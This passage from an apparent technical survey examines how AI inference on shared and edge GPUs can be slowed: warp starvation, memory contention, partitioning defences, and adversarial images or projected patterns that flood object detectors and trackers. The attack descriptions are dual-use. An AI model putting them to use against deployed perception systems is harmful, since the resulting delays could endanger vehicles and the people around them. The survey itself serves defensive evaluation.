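3. Whenever the load/store unit has room, the scheduler chooses the warp from the earlier launch, provided it has another read ready. The attacker's warp always does.
4. The victim's read gets through only after a long wait, apparently because the hardware has a time limit. In the worst case, the victim's warp manages one read about every 32,768 clock cycles.
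5. A kernel finishes only when its last thread block finishes, so one starved block holds up the whole kernel.

At a clock speed of 1.4 GHz, 32,768 cycles last about 23 microseconds. A warp that issues 1,000 reads would spend about 23 ms waiting, which is most of the 33 ms between camera frames.

Han and Talbot tested the attack on three generations of data-centre GPU, the V100, A100 and H100. The attacker and victim were separate processes, and NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) let their kernels run at the same time. The victims were 11 kernels from NVIDIA's own software libraries, plus a simple arithmetic loop for comparison. The table gives some of the slowdowns from a single hostile warp.

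| Victim | A100 | H100 | V100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 512 × 512 matrices | 750× | 557× | 3.7× |
| Multiplying 2,048 × 2,048 matrices | 347× | 563× | 1.2× |
| Two-dimensional Fourier transform | 132× | 98× | 1.3× |
| Sorting about 4 million values | 85× | 88× | 2.0× |
| Collecting scattered values from memory | 1.1× | 1.0× | 1.1× |
| Arithmetic with no memory reads | 1.0× | 1.4× | 1.0× |

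With one hostile warp on every SM, the worst slowdown on the A100 rose to 1,221×. These figures are worrying because matrix multiplication is the main work of most neural networks, although Han and Talbot did not test a complete model. The attack moves no data through the GPU's main memory, so a check on memory traffic would not reveal it.

The attack has several requirements, and it fails when any of them is missing:

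- The GPU must have the weakness. The V100 did not show the long waits, and its worst slowdown was 13.6×, with a hostile warp on every SM.
- The two programs must share an SM at the same moment. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which gives each tenant its own SMs, prevents this. So does a victim that uses up a resource such as the registers, because the attacker's warp then has no room.
- The victim must depend on the load/store unit. A kernel that does arithmetic on data it already holds in registers barely slows down.
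- The attacker must start first. When the victim started first, each of its reads waited only a few hundred cycles.

The last requirement may be easy to meet. An inference program launches new kernels for every input, so a hostile kernel that keeps running would be older than almost all of them.

Han and Talbot tested no edge GPU. Their results apply most directly to a near-edge server with an A100 or H100 whose tenants share it through MPS. The V100, which AI@EDGE used in its near-edge server, was the least affected of the three GPUs. The Jetson Orin Nano's GPU is from broadly the same generation as the A100, so it could have a similar weakness. But Chakraborty and colleagues note that the Jetson boards they tested did not support MPS. Where processes take turns on the whole GPU, a hostile warp and its victim are never on the same SM at once, so this attack should not work between them.

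### Competition for cache and bandwidth

Programs that never share an SM still share a cache and the connection to main memory. A competing program can fill the cache with its own data, so the model has to fetch its data from main memory again, where its requests queue behind the competitor's.

How much this slows the model depends on whether its arithmetic or its data movement takes longer. If an operation needs 5 ms of arithmetic and 2 ms of data movement, and the two run at the same time, it can lose 60% of its bandwidth without slowing down, because moving the data then takes 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 ms. If it needs 2 ms of arithmetic and 5 ms of data movement, the same loss lengthens it from 5 ms to 12.5 ms.

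*PairSight* (2026) found this pattern in about 7,700 pairs of neural-network operations that shared a GPU. When each program had its own SMs, most of the remaining interference came from the shared path to memory. The slowdown correlated strongly with how much cache traffic the affected operation produced when it ran alone, but not with any measured property of its competitor. The competitor's memory traffic mattered mainly in comparisons that kept the affected operation the same. An operator can therefore learn much about a model's vulnerability by measuring the model, without knowing what an attacker might run.

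Language models are especially vulnerable to competition for memory bandwidth, because they read nearly all their weights for each token when they serve one user at a time. In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) measured an 8-billion-weight model on the DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer with 128 GB of unified memory. Each token required reading 15.2 GB and took about 70 ms, so the model alone used more than three quarters of the machine's rated bandwidth of 273 GB per second. A competing program that used 100 GB per second would take over a third of the Spark's bandwidth, but only about 2% of the 4,800 GB per second available on an H200, a data-centre GPU.

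### CPU programs that slow the GPU

Where the CPU and GPU share memory, a hostile program does not need access to the GPU. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Resources in Intel's Integrated CPU-GPU Platforms* (Bechtel and Yun, 2022) tested this on two Intel chips with built-in GPUs: a Coffee Lake desktop processor and a Tiger Lake embedded processor. On both, the CPU and GPU share the main memory and the last-level cache, the largest cache on the chip. The hostile programs ran without special privileges on CPU cores that the victim was not using, and wrote to memory as fast as they could.

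Bechtel and Yun tested their attacks on 11 standard GPU benchmarks, none of them a neural network. The worst affected, a fluid simulation, ran about 10 times slower on the desktop chip and 2.6 times slower on the embedded one. The gap is partly due to a difference in the attacks. On the desktop chip, Bechtel and Yun could aim the traffic at a single section of the memory, which was more disruptive than spreading it out. They could not work out the embedded chip's memory layout well enough to do the same there. The study also reports larger slowdowns, about 70 times on the desktop chip and 12 times on the embedded one, but those were for programs running on the CPU, and most GPU kernels slowed much less.

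The embedded chip can divide its last-level cache between the CPU and GPU. When Bechtel and Yun gave the GPU 11 of the 12 parts, the average slowdown under the worst attack fell from 90% to 49%. The partition stopped the hostile programs from displacing the GPU's cached data, but they could still compete with the GPU for bandwidth to main memory.

In *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore*, the same two researchers, Bechtel and Yun (2023), ran a prototype of a car's head-up display on a Jetson Nano. The display overlays warnings on the driver's view of the road. A neural network on the GPU estimated where the driver was looking, while a tracking program on the CPU worked out the vehicle's position from camera images. Both had to process 20 frames per second, so each frame had to be ready within 50 ms.

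The researchers then ran hostile programs on all four CPU cores. The display's own programs had priority, so the hostile programs could run only when a core was free, and the tracking program had its own share of the cache. Even so, the network's average time rose from 34 ms to about 48 ms. This is just inside the limit, although some frames may have exceeded it. The paper also gives an average of 36 ms for what seems to be the same test, so the slowdown was somewhere between 6% and 40%.

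The hostile programs affected the tracking program far more. It processed only 26% of the camera's frames, down from more than 97% without them, and could not produce a complete path. The head-up display would have failed even though its neural network was still roughly on time. An operator who measures only inference time could miss such a failure.

Competing programs can also slow accelerators other than GPUs. *Integrating NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA) with RISC-V SoC on FireSim* (2019) ran the object detector YOLOv3 on a simulated chip with a dedicated neural-network accelerator. Four CPU programs that wrote to memory continuously had no effect on the detector when their data fitted in each core's private cache. The detector took up to 2.1 times as long when the data fitted only in the shared cache, and up to 2.5 times as long when the data fitted only in main memory.

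### GPU programs that slow the CPU

Inference can also slow down programs running on the CPU, and on some newer devices this seems to be the larger problem. Zhang and Ma ran typical robot software on the DGX Spark's CPU, including programs that map nearby obstacles and estimate distances using two cameras. These programs took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when a language model was generating text on the GPU. The same test showed no slowdown on a server with an H200 GPU, which has memory separate from the CPU's.

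The GPU tends to win the competition for memory because it can have thousands of requests waiting at once, while a CPU core can have only a few. Limiting the GPU did little to speed up the CPU programs. When Zhang and Ma cut the language model from 48 SMs to 8, the CPU programs were still nearly as slow. Reducing the GPU's clock speed by more than half shortened the programs' typical running time by only 7%, because the slower GPU could still keep the memory busy.

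A hostile GPU program could exploit this on a robot or vehicle without touching the inference process. If the CPU takes too long to decode camera images or plan a path, the model's output arrives late or goes unused.

### Limits on memory traffic

The two research groups tried different ways of limiting bandwidth use. On the Jetson Nano, Bechtel and Yun used a control in the memory hardware to slow all of the GPU's memory accesses, and had the operating system pause hostile CPU programs that used the shared cache too heavily. The tracking program then worked again, with a typical position error of at most 0.29 metres in all five test recordings, just under the 0.3 metres they considered acceptable. However, this slowed the neural network to an average time of 49 ms, which left almost no time to spare. At the strongest setting, the network took 73 ms and could no longer keep up with the camera.

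The limit on cache use was necessary because the most effective hostile program took its data from the cache and hardly used main memory. An ordinary limit on memory bandwidth would not have affected it. *Protecting real-time GPU kernels on integrated CPU-GPU SoC platforms* (2017) describes an earlier scheme for the Jetson TX2 that also counted and restricted what the less important CPU cores did.

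The DGX Spark has no usable bandwidth counters or controls, so Zhang and Ma's scheduler, Ripple, instead divides a model's work into pieces as small as a single layer. It uses the amount of data each piece will move to decide when to run it, and starts a piece only if the CPU programs can still meet their deadlines despite the delay. In one test, the worst-affected CPU program missed 99.7% of its deadlines without any management and 0.8% with Ripple, while the language model's output fell from 9.6 to 7.0 tokens per second with Ripple.

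Ripple relies on the inference software to pause when the scheduler signals it, and a hostile program would ignore the signal. The Jetson Nano's hardware control works without a program's cooperation, but it slows the whole GPU, including the model the operator wants to protect.

Chip makers may not fix this kind of interference with a security update. In April 2026, researchers told Intel and AMD about a related attack by one CPU program on another. According to *SBA* (2026), Intel replied in September that it did not consider the issue a security vulnerability, though it accepted that such contention could slow applications significantly. The reply did not concern GPUs, but the same reasoning could easily apply to them, since programs that share memory normally compete for it.

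### Hijacked GPUs in the field

The recorded cases of GPU hijacking mostly involve unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues, 2018) describes one at ESEA, a video-game service. Someone hid a Bitcoin-mining program in the software that ESEA's users installed. The program secretly used their GPUs, and the load overheated and damaged some of the machines. These were gamers' own computers, not edge devices.

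Attackers install miners to make money, and slowing other programs is a side effect. They have a reason to keep a miner unnoticed and might run it only when the GPU is otherwise idle. On a roadside unit, however, a miner that also ran while the GPU was busy could have much the same effect as Puspa and Chowdhury's competing program. Edge devices can appeal to these attackers because their GPUs often have spare capacity and nobody is nearby to hear a fan speed up. Each device is less powerful than a gaming PC and therefore less profitable, so an attacker would probably want to take over many at once.

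Neither Mittal and colleagues nor Puspa and Chowdhury describe a real case in which someone hijacked an edge device's GPU, whether for mining or to deny service. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because operators of transport systems rarely monitor their GPUs, according to Puspa and Chowdhury, and a hijacked device that still works, but slowly, could easily pass for an old or overloaded one.

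## Can dividing the GPU stop one program from starving another?

Programs on one GPU slow each other down because they use the same parts of the chip, so one defence is to give each program its own part. NVIDIA offers four ways to share a GPU: time-slicing, Multi-Process Service (MPS), Green Contexts and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). MIG separates programs the most, but they still share one power budget.

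### What each method separates

Programs usually share a GPU by time-slicing, which means they take turns on the whole chip. Between turns, the GPU saves one program's state to memory and loads the next one's. Because only one program is active at a time, an illegal memory access in one does not crash the others, as Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues explain in *Guardian* (2024). However, time-slicing does not protect a program from an aggressive program sharing the GPU, as VG and PS note in *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025), or divide up the memory.

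MPS lets kernels from several processes run at once, which makes use of idle SMs. Each process keeps its own memory addresses, so it cannot overwrite another's data. The operator can limit each process to a percentage of the GPU's threads, but according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, this limit does not reserve resources for any process. Kernels from two processes may still run on the same SM, as the load/store-unit attack requires.

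Crashes are a more serious problem with MPS. When one process causes a fatal GPU fault, every process on that GPU has to exit before the MPS server accepts new work. A hostile program could therefore take down an inference service on the same GPU without competing with it for resources. Pavlidakis and colleagues found that an illegal memory access by one program ended both the MPS server and the other programs. Their system, Guardian, prevents this by confining each program's memory accesses to its own area, which slows programs by 9% on average. Guardian is not designed to stop one program from slowing another.

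Removing a hostile program from a GPU that uses MPS is also risky, because killing it mid-computation can make the other programs hang. NVIDIA provides a command that ends the program safely, but does not support it on Tegra, the family of chips in Jetson boards.

Newer versions of MPS separate programs more strictly. They allow fixed partitions, which NVIDIA's *Common Tasks* describes as groups of SMs that only the assigned programs can use. From driver release 610, the driver can stop the program that caused a fault and let the others keep running, though NVIDIA calls this protection partial. The latest version adds memory quotas for containers, according to NVIDIA's *MPS v3 Memory Partitioning*.

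Green Contexts let a program assign particular SMs to different parts of its own work. In an example from NVIDIA's *Green Contexts*, a long kernel occupies every SM, so an urgent one has to wait until some of the long kernel's thread blocks finish. If the program confines the long kernel to 80% of the SMs, the urgent one can normally start at once on the rest. Green Contexts normally work within one process. Separate processes still take turns on the GPU unless they also use MPS, according to a reply in the forum thread *Using Green Context in CUDA on Jetson Devices with Ampere Architecture*.

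MIG in effect splits one GPU into several smaller ones. On the RTX PRO 5000, a workstation card, the smallest partition gets a quarter of the SMs, memory and shared cache, according to NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*. NVIDIA says that each partition also has its own memory bandwidth and that the hardware keeps a fault in one from spreading to the others. Because the partitions don't share SMs, MIG also stops the load/store-unit attack.

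| | Time-slicing | MPS | Green Contexts | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMs | Used in turns | Shared, unless the operator sets fixed partitions | Separate, if all work uses Green Contexts | Separate |
| Shared cache and memory bandwidth | Used in turns | Shared | Shared | Separate |
| Memory capacity | Shared | Shared, with optional limits | Shared | Separate on graphics cards, shared on Jetson Thor |
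| Crashes | Mostly contained | Can spread to every program | Can spread within the process | Contained |
| Power | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |

### Two models on one GPU

Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested how well these methods protect a model that has to answer on time. They tested MIG on an A100, a data-centre GPU, and Green Contexts on two edge boards, the Jetson Orin Nano and the larger Jetson AGX Orin. They also tried time-slicing and MPS on all three. The programs were six ordinary image-recognition models, each processing one image at a time. For each model, the experiment went like this:

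1. The researchers ran the model alone and raised its rate until an inference finished late. The highest rate that survived three further runs of 1,000 inferences without a late result became its stable rate.
2. They kept this copy running at its stable rate. Each inference had to finish within 1 ÷ rate, so at 50 images per second the limit was 20 ms.
3. They started a competing copy of the same model at one image per second and gradually sped it up to its own stable rate.
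4. They counted how many of the original copy's inferences finished late.

This is a strict test, because a model at its highest stable rate has almost no slack.

The researchers divided the A100 into two equal MIG partitions. With medium-sized models, time-slicing produced the most late inferences and MPS far fewer. MIG kept the number close to zero, however fast the competing copy ran. With the largest models, a few inferences were late even under MIG when the competing copy ran fast, so the separation was not complete. The smallest models had few late inferences under any method, probably because two copies together did not need the whole GPU.

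On the Orin Nano, Green Contexts gave each copy four of the board's eight SMs but failed to isolate the two copies, even though the test was easier for Green Contexts than for time-slicing or MPS. The researchers measured the stable rate with four SMs for Green Contexts, but with all eight for the other two methods. ConvNeXt-Large, the biggest of the models, managed 33 images per second with the whole GPU and 18 with half of it. Under time-slicing or MPS, the two copies' combined load eventually reached 66 images per second on a board that could process about 33, so late results were inevitable. Under Green Contexts, the combined load reached only 36, or 18 for each copy's four SMs.

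The cause seems to have been power. With both copies busy, the board drew close to 20 watts, the most it supports, and the GPU's clock repeatedly fell to about half its maximum speed. Each copy still had its four SMs, but they ran much more slowly. At 18 images per second, ConvNeXt-Large has about 56 ms for each image. If arithmetic takes most of that time, halving the clock speed increases it to about 111 ms, and nearly every image is late while the clock stays low.

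To test this explanation, Martín and colleagues moved to the AGX Orin, which has the same type of GPU but 16 SMs and a power limit of up to 50 watts. They again gave each copy four SMs and fixed the clock at the Nano's maximum of 1.02 GHz. Late inferences fell sharply, and the isolation was close to MIG's on the A100. The isolation held even when they pushed the competing copy past its stable rate, so that it missed its own deadlines.

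The AGX Orin also has more memory bandwidth than the Nano, so the two tests differed in more than power. In a further experiment that partly addresses this, the researchers ran four copies with four SMs each, which used the whole chip and must have increased competition for memory. The clock stayed steady, the board stayed well below its power limit, and Green Contexts still clearly beat time-slicing with the largest model.

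### A shared power budget

Programs running on separate SMs still share the board's power budget. A co-tenant confined to its own SMs can push the whole board to its power limit, and the board then slows every program. This also applies to MIG, because the partitions of a GPU share its power limit. The problem is likely to be worse at the edge, because a Jetson has much less power available than an A100 in a server.

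Smaller partitions help somewhat, since average power rose with the number of SMs in use on both the A100 and the Nano. An operator could leave some SMs unassigned to keep the total below the limit. On the Nano that is impossible with two Green Contexts, because each needs at least four SMs and the board has only eight. The alternative is to plan for the lower clock speed:

safe rate ≈ stable rate at full clock × (lowest clock ÷ full clock)

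For ConvNeXt-Large on half a Nano, this gives 18 × 0.5 = 9 images per second. At that rate, the model would stay on time even while the board slowed down, but the operator would give up half of the partition's normal capacity.

These experiments ran two copies of the same model on ordinary workloads, with no attacker. A hostile program could choose work that draws more power or moves more data, so the results are probably closer to a best case than a worst case.

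Martín and colleagues ran MPS on the Jetson Orin boards with JetPack 6.2, NVIDIA's software for Jetson, although Chakraborty and colleagues had reported that their boards didn't support it. The load/store-unit attack might therefore be possible on a Jetson, if its GPU has the same weakness as the A100.

### Programs that ignore Green Contexts

A Green Context limits which SMs its own work can use, but does not necessarily keep other work off those SMs. In the forum post *Green-context SM provisioning vs the primary context*, a developer tested this on an RTX 5060 Ti, a desktop card with 36 SMs. A time-critical task ran on eight SMs in a Green Context, while image rendering in the same process ran outside any Green Context and used all 36 SMs, including those eight. The task's typical time did not change, but its 95th-percentile time rose from 0.59 ms to 2.97 ms. When the developer confined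 the same competing load to the other 28 SMs, the typical time rose by only about a microsecond.

Green Contexts therefore suit an operator who controls all the software on the device and wants to keep its parts from interfering with each other. They offer little protection against an attacker, who has no reason to confine a hostile program.

Even when every program takes part, memory traffic remains a problem. In the same developer's tests, a complete renderer in its own Green Context still added 3.1 ms to the time-critical task. The delay was the same whether the renderer had 8, 16 or 28 SMs, so the developer attributed it to competition for memory.

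In *Green Context SM Partitioning on RTX PRO 4000 Blackwell*, another developer reports a similar problem on a workstation card. A radar program had to rearrange incoming data every 50 microseconds. This step moved 70 GB per second when it ran alone, but only 37 GB per second while a large matrix multiplication ran on other SMs. Together the two used 40% of the card's rated memory bandwidth, so a program can get less bandwidth than it needs even when total use is low. These are individual users' reports, but they agree with what *PairSight* found about programs on separate SMs.

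### Which edge hardware supports MIG

Until recently, MIG was available only on servers and workstations. NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* lists data-centre GPUs such as the A30, A100, H100 and B200, and two families of workstation and server cards, the RTX PRO 5000 and 6000. A near-edge server could use any of these, but most plausibly a smaller one such as the A30, which has 24 GB of memory and splits into up to four partitions. The list does not include the V100 from AI@EDGE's near-edge server, the L40S from the Fill and Squeeze tests or any Jetson Orin board.

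JetPack 7.2 added MIG to Jetson Thor in 2026. It divides the GPU's 20 SMs into a partition of 12 for general AI and graphics and a partition of 8 for robotics, control or safety-critical work. According to NVIDIA's *Deploy Agentic-Ready AI at the Edge with Memory Efficiency*, each partition has dedicated SMs, cache and memory bandwidth. The announcement does not include measurements of how much a heavy load in one partition affects the other.

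Thor's partitions do not divide memory capacity. NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)* guide for Jetson lists 0.00 GiB of memory for each partition type, and a user who tested the feature reports that both partitions use the same memory. A program in the large partition could therefore fill the board's memory and cause failures in the small one, so the operator still needs memory limits.

The feature also seems immature. In the forum thread *Jetson Thor MIG support*, the same user reports that programs on the small partition hung at startup if the large one was already running an inference server. Killing the hung program did not help, and the user had to delete and recreate the partitions before the small one was usable again. If this happened on a robot, a safety program that crashed might be unable to restart while the language model on the other partition kept working. An NVIDIA employee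 could not reproduce the hang, but tested with a matrix multiplication that eventually finished rather than a server that ran continuously.

Another user, in *NVIDIA GPU in Kubernetes (MicroK8s) on Nvidia Jetson AGX Thor*, had to recreate the partitions after every reboot. A roadside unit that loses power would need a script to recreate them before any model starts. The same user could not assign partitions through Kubernetes, software that places programs on machines. Every program Kubernetes started received the whole GPU. NVIDIA was looking into the problem, and later versions may fix it.

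### Sharing a GPU with the radio at a cell site

Mobile operators have a particular reason to share GPUs. Some 5G equipment now uses a GPU to process radio signals, including the error correction that recovers data from a noisy signal. This work rises and falls with the number of people using their phones, so the GPU has spare capacity at quiet times. *ScaleRAN* (2026) argues for lending that capacity to AI programs and giving radio processing priority when traffic picks up.

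*Eunoia* (2026) reports that one program can starve another when nothing manages how they share a GPU. The researchers built a 5G network in their lab, with a real radio unit and four emulated phones. The radio software ran on a server with a GH200, which combines a CPU with a data-centre GPU. The same GPU ran TimelyLLM, which serves language models for controlling robots. TimelyLLM took most of the SMs, and the radio software began to miss its 3 ms deadline for processing signals from the phones. Transmission errors increased, and the radio software crashed after about 120 seconds.

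The language model was not malicious, but it took down the network for every connected phone. When the researchers used their own software, Eunoia, to estimate how many SMs the radio needed and gave TimelyLLM only the rest, both ran stably. They did not test Eunoia against a program designed to take more than its share.

Such a program might exploit the delay in getting SMs back. Thread blocks normally run to completion, so if an AI program borrows SMs for a 20 ms kernel and radio traffic then picks up, the radio could be unable to use them for several of its 3 ms deadlines. The operator could permanently reserve a minimum number of SMs for the radio, but this would leave some capacity idle.

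A fixed MIG partition avoids the problem by reserving the radio's SMs for the radio. *SLA-Aware Distributed LLM Inference Across Device-RAN-Cloud* (2026) reports a test on a server GPU in which the radio's timing stayed healthy with up to 20 AI clients on the other partitions. Without MIG, the cluster software gave the whole GPU to the radio and did not start the AI programs, so the experiment had no comparison. The result is evidence that the radio and AI programs can run side by side under MIG, but it does not show how much MIG contributed.

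MIG has one known gap on the GH200 that could slow programs down. When the GPU often reads data held in the CPU's memory, the chip automatically moves that data into the GPU's own, faster memory. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) found that all partitions share the counters that trigger these moves, so a program in one partition can delay or prevent moves for another. The affected program keeps running but has to keep reading that data from the CPU's memory. The researchers studied this mainly as a way to leak information, and NVIDIA told them it did not consider the leak a security issue. The effect should be minimal for a model that fits entirely in the GPU's memory.

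### What partitions cost

A partition slows down a model that would otherwise have had the whole GPU. Thor's small partition has 8 of the 20 SMs, so a model limited by arithmetic takes about 2.5 times as long there. A camera running at 30 frames per second allows about 33 ms per image. A model that needs 10 ms per image on the whole GPU takes 25 ms in the partition and can still keep up, but one that needs 15 ms takes 37.5 ms and misses every deadline, even without an attack.

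Martín and colleagues' stable rates show how much performance a program loses when it gets only part of the GPU. On the Orin Nano, halving the number of SMs lowered the rates by 38% to 45%. On the A100, moving from the whole GPU to one of the two MIG partitions lowered them by 0% to 20%, depending on the model. Oddly, the two largest models lost nothing. In a separate test, one of them, ConvNeXt-Large, processed images faster in proportion to the size of its partition, so its stable rate may have depended on something other than the GPU, such as delays on the CPU.

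Fixed partition sizes also waste some capacity. The A100 has seven slices, so two partitions of three slices each leave one idle. On the RTX PRO 4000, the developer could assign at most 48 of the 70 SMs to Green Contexts. A busy program also cannot use an idle program's partition under either MIG or the fixed partitions of MPS. At a cell site, a radio partition large enough for the busiest hour would be mostly idle at night.

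The operator cannot easily resize MIG partitions to match demand. Changing the layout requires a GPU reset, according to AWS, which recommends time-slicing to customers who need frequent changes. Every program on the GPU has to stop before the reset, including the one the partitions were meant to protect. Pavlidakis and colleagues put the delay at hundreds of milliseconds, and a camera at 30 frames per second produces nine frames in 300 ms. The delay can be longer on Thor, where the user who reported the hangs had to reboot the whole board to turn MIG back on after disabling it.

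## Can an input alone overload the device?

Some images and prompts take far longer to process than others of the same size. Partitioning the GPU keeps other programs from using the model's share of it, but does not help when the extra work comes from the model's own input.

An input alone can overload a device even when the device runs a plain feedforward network, which does the same calculations for every input. An object detector usually passes its results to ordinary software that removes duplicates and tracks objects from frame to frame, and this software has more work to do when the network reports more objects. Gu, Gao and colleagues call the general pattern "intermediate-work amplification" in their September 2026 survey, *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*. An input of ordinary size produces an unusually large number of intermediate items, all of which a later stage has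 to process.

### From candidate boxes to tracks

A typical camera system handles each frame in three stages:

1. The detector, a neural network, proposes thousands of candidate boxes, each with a confidence score. Software discards those with low scores.
2. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps the most confident one and removes others that overlap it heavily.
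3. A tracker links the surviving boxes, or detections, to objects from earlier frames, so that the system can tell which way a pedestrian is walking.

The network takes about the same time on every frame, but non-maximum suppression (NMS) can take much longer on some frames because in the worst case it compares every candidate detection with every other. A hundred candidates need 4,950 comparisons, and 20,000 need about 200 million.

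The tracker keeps a list of tracks, one for each object it is following. It predicts where each object should be in the new frame and compares the predictions with the detections. With M tracks and N detections,

comparisons ≈ M × N

Choosing the best set of matches can take longer still. A detection that matches no track may start a new track. A track that matches no detection stays on the list, often for 30 frames, in case the object has only passed behind something. False detections in one frame can therefore add processing time to many later frames.

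Suppose the software allows 100 detections per frame and keeps unmatched tracks for 30 frames. An attacker who produces 100 new false detections every frame can build up about 3,000 tracks. The tracker then makes about 300,000 comparisons per frame, instead of the roughly 400 needed for a street with 20 real objects.

### Attacks on duplicate removal

In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered images so that the detector reported objects that were not there. On a Jetson NX, an edge board, two small YOLOv5 models normally took 16.4 and 11.5 ms per image. The altered images took 13 and 11 times as long on average, or roughly 210 and 130 ms. Most produced more than 20,000 false candidates, close to the models' ceiling of 25,200.

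In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) re-examined Overload and three similar attacks with the EVADE test framework and concluded that such attacks are "just fantasy" in their current form. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, the study covered 7 hardware platforms and 15 YOLO models. Its most damaging finding was that images that flooded one model failed against other YOLO versions and sizes, so an attacker has to know exactly which model the device runs. Two of the attacks add one fixed pattern to every image, and those patterns stopped working on a different set of driving images.

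Newer models also limit how much work an attacker can add. YOLOv5 can pass about 25,000 candidates to NMS and YOLOv8 only 8,000, which cuts the worst-case number of comparisons about tenfold. In the EVADE tests, capping the output of NMS at 10 detections reduced the number from attacked images from between 152 and 300 to between 6 and 8, close to the 5 that ordinary images produced.

Gu and colleagues have reservations about two of these results. The cap applies after NMS finishes, so the count could not have exceeded 10 however long NMS took, and the test does not show that NMS ran faster. The conclusion about hardware is also indirect. EVADE timed NMS on artificial sets of boxes and compared the times with limits of 100 to 500 ms, instead of timing every attack on every platform. On a GPU, NMS stayed within those limits for any number of boxes the models could produce. On a CPU, NMS could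 take 2 seconds with YOLOv5 but stayed under 500 ms with YOLOv8.

Those limits are generous for a camera that delivers a frame every 33 ms. *Can't Slow Me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector on a Jetson Orin NX ran at only 13 frames per second under attack, or about 77 ms per frame. That is acceptable by EVADE's standard but more than twice as long as a 30-frame-per-second camera allows, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. An earlier version of the paper (2024) found that Overload still lengthened running times by 1.1 to 13.5 times after the researchers converted the models to ONNX and TensorRT, two formats that speed up inference. The researchers then trained the detector on attacked images, which brought it back to 43 frames per second.

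### SlowTrack

A cap on detections only partly protects the tracker, because it limits the number of detections (N) but not the number of tracks (M). The attack in *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits this gap. It makes false objects appear, then reappear shortly before the tracker would delete them, so the list of tracks keeps growing.

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on three desktop graphics cards with four combinations of detector and tracker. On average, tracking slowed by a factor of about 450 and the whole pipeline by a factor of about 28. They then added delays based on their desktop measurements to a simulated self-driving car. The car crashed in 95% of 80 runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks and none without an attack.

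The edge measurements come from *TrackShield* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026), which tested the attack on a Jetson AGX Orin running the YOLOX-S detector and the ByteTrack tracker. The main test used a video of pedestrians.

| | Normal video | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tracks | 20.5 | 1,678 |
| Tracking time per frame | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms |
| Whole pipeline, slowest 1% of frames | At least 41.4 ms | At least 190.9 ms |
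| Frames that took longer than 50 ms | 0% | 100% |
| Tracking accuracy | 57.57 | −1,544.08 |

The accuracy score comes from a separate run on the same video. It starts at 100 and falls with every missed object, false object and confused identity, so it has no lower limit. (In the survey, the score for this attack falls from 57.19 to 1.08, which would also make the tracker useless.) The attacked frames contained about 470 false objects each, so anyone looking at the output would notice the problem.

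The researchers knew the model in full and set no limit on how much they altered the images, so the result is better evidence of how an edge tracker performs under a flood than of how easily an attacker could cause one. The attack's effect also depended on the scene. It worked on six of seven videos, but on the busiest one the number of tracks rose by only a fifth and the pipeline slowed by 6%.

### TrackFlood

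Some newer detectors learn to report each object only once, so they do not need NMS. This removes Overload's target but not SlowTrack's. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors on a Jetson AGX Orin. For each detector, they computed a fixed pattern and added it to 593 frames of driving video that they had not used to create it.

The detector's running time on the GPU changed by no more than 1%. The extra work fell on the tracker, which ran on the board's CPU, so an operator watching only the GPU would have missed the cause. The table compares two patterns. The weaker one changes each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels and is hard to see, and the other is four times as strong. A frame counts as late if it takes more than 33 ms.

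| Detector and tracker | Slowdown, small pattern | Late frames | Slowdown, large pattern | Late frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 with ByteTrack | 1.47× | 0% | 6.90× | 62% |
| YOLO26 with ByteTrack | 1.18× | 0% | 3.10× | 0% |
| RT-DETR with ByteTrack | 1.09× | 0% | 1.90× | 26% |
| YOLOv10 with OC-SORT | 2.11× | 0% | 13.54× | 100% |
| YOLOv10 with BoT-SORT | 1.14× | 12% | 3.30× | 100% |

The small pattern had a measurable effect but did little harm with ByteTrack or OC-SORT. The large one raised YOLOv10's output from about 6 detections per frame to 238, and neither tracker could reliably process that many in time.

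BoT-SORT had late frames even with the small pattern, although its slowdown was modest. This tracker first corrects for camera movement, which takes about 12 to 21 ms with or without an attack and leaves much less of the 33 ms for everything else. A pattern half as strong as the small one slowed the pipeline by only 1%, but 7% of frames were late.

### Getting the altered image to the device

In all these edge tests, the researchers altered the images digitally. To do the same to a roadside camera, an attacker would have to change frames between the camera and the detector, for example through a compromised camera driver. Anyone with that access could also blank the picture, so the slowdown adds little to what they can already do. A server that accepts images from many clients is more exposed, because the attacker only has to send an altered image, and processing it could delay everyone else's.

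A physical attack needs no access to the device. In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) projected patterns into the scene and filmed them from a moving vehicle. Perception then took 2.5 seconds on average, with 99% of the delay in tracking and 1% in NMS. Muller, Song and colleagues also used a projector in their DetStorm attack, and criticised earlier work for relying on digital changes or large, conspicuous patches. According to the survey, DetStorm's longest delay was 8.1 seconds. Two of EVADE's three authors, Monteuuis and Petit, also co-wrote DetStorm. EVADE does not test DetStorm because its code was not public, but argues that it would share the weaknesses of the attacks that were tested.

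A projector has to stay near the road and probably works poorly in daylight. The attacker also needs to know the detector well, though that may be easy when the device runs an unmodified, publicly available YOLO model.

### When a slow stage makes a slow system

Tracking slowed by a factor of 43 on the AGX Orin, but the whole pipeline slowed by a factor of only 4.5. If the stages run one after another and the attack affects only one of them,

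total slowdown = (1 − f) + f × k

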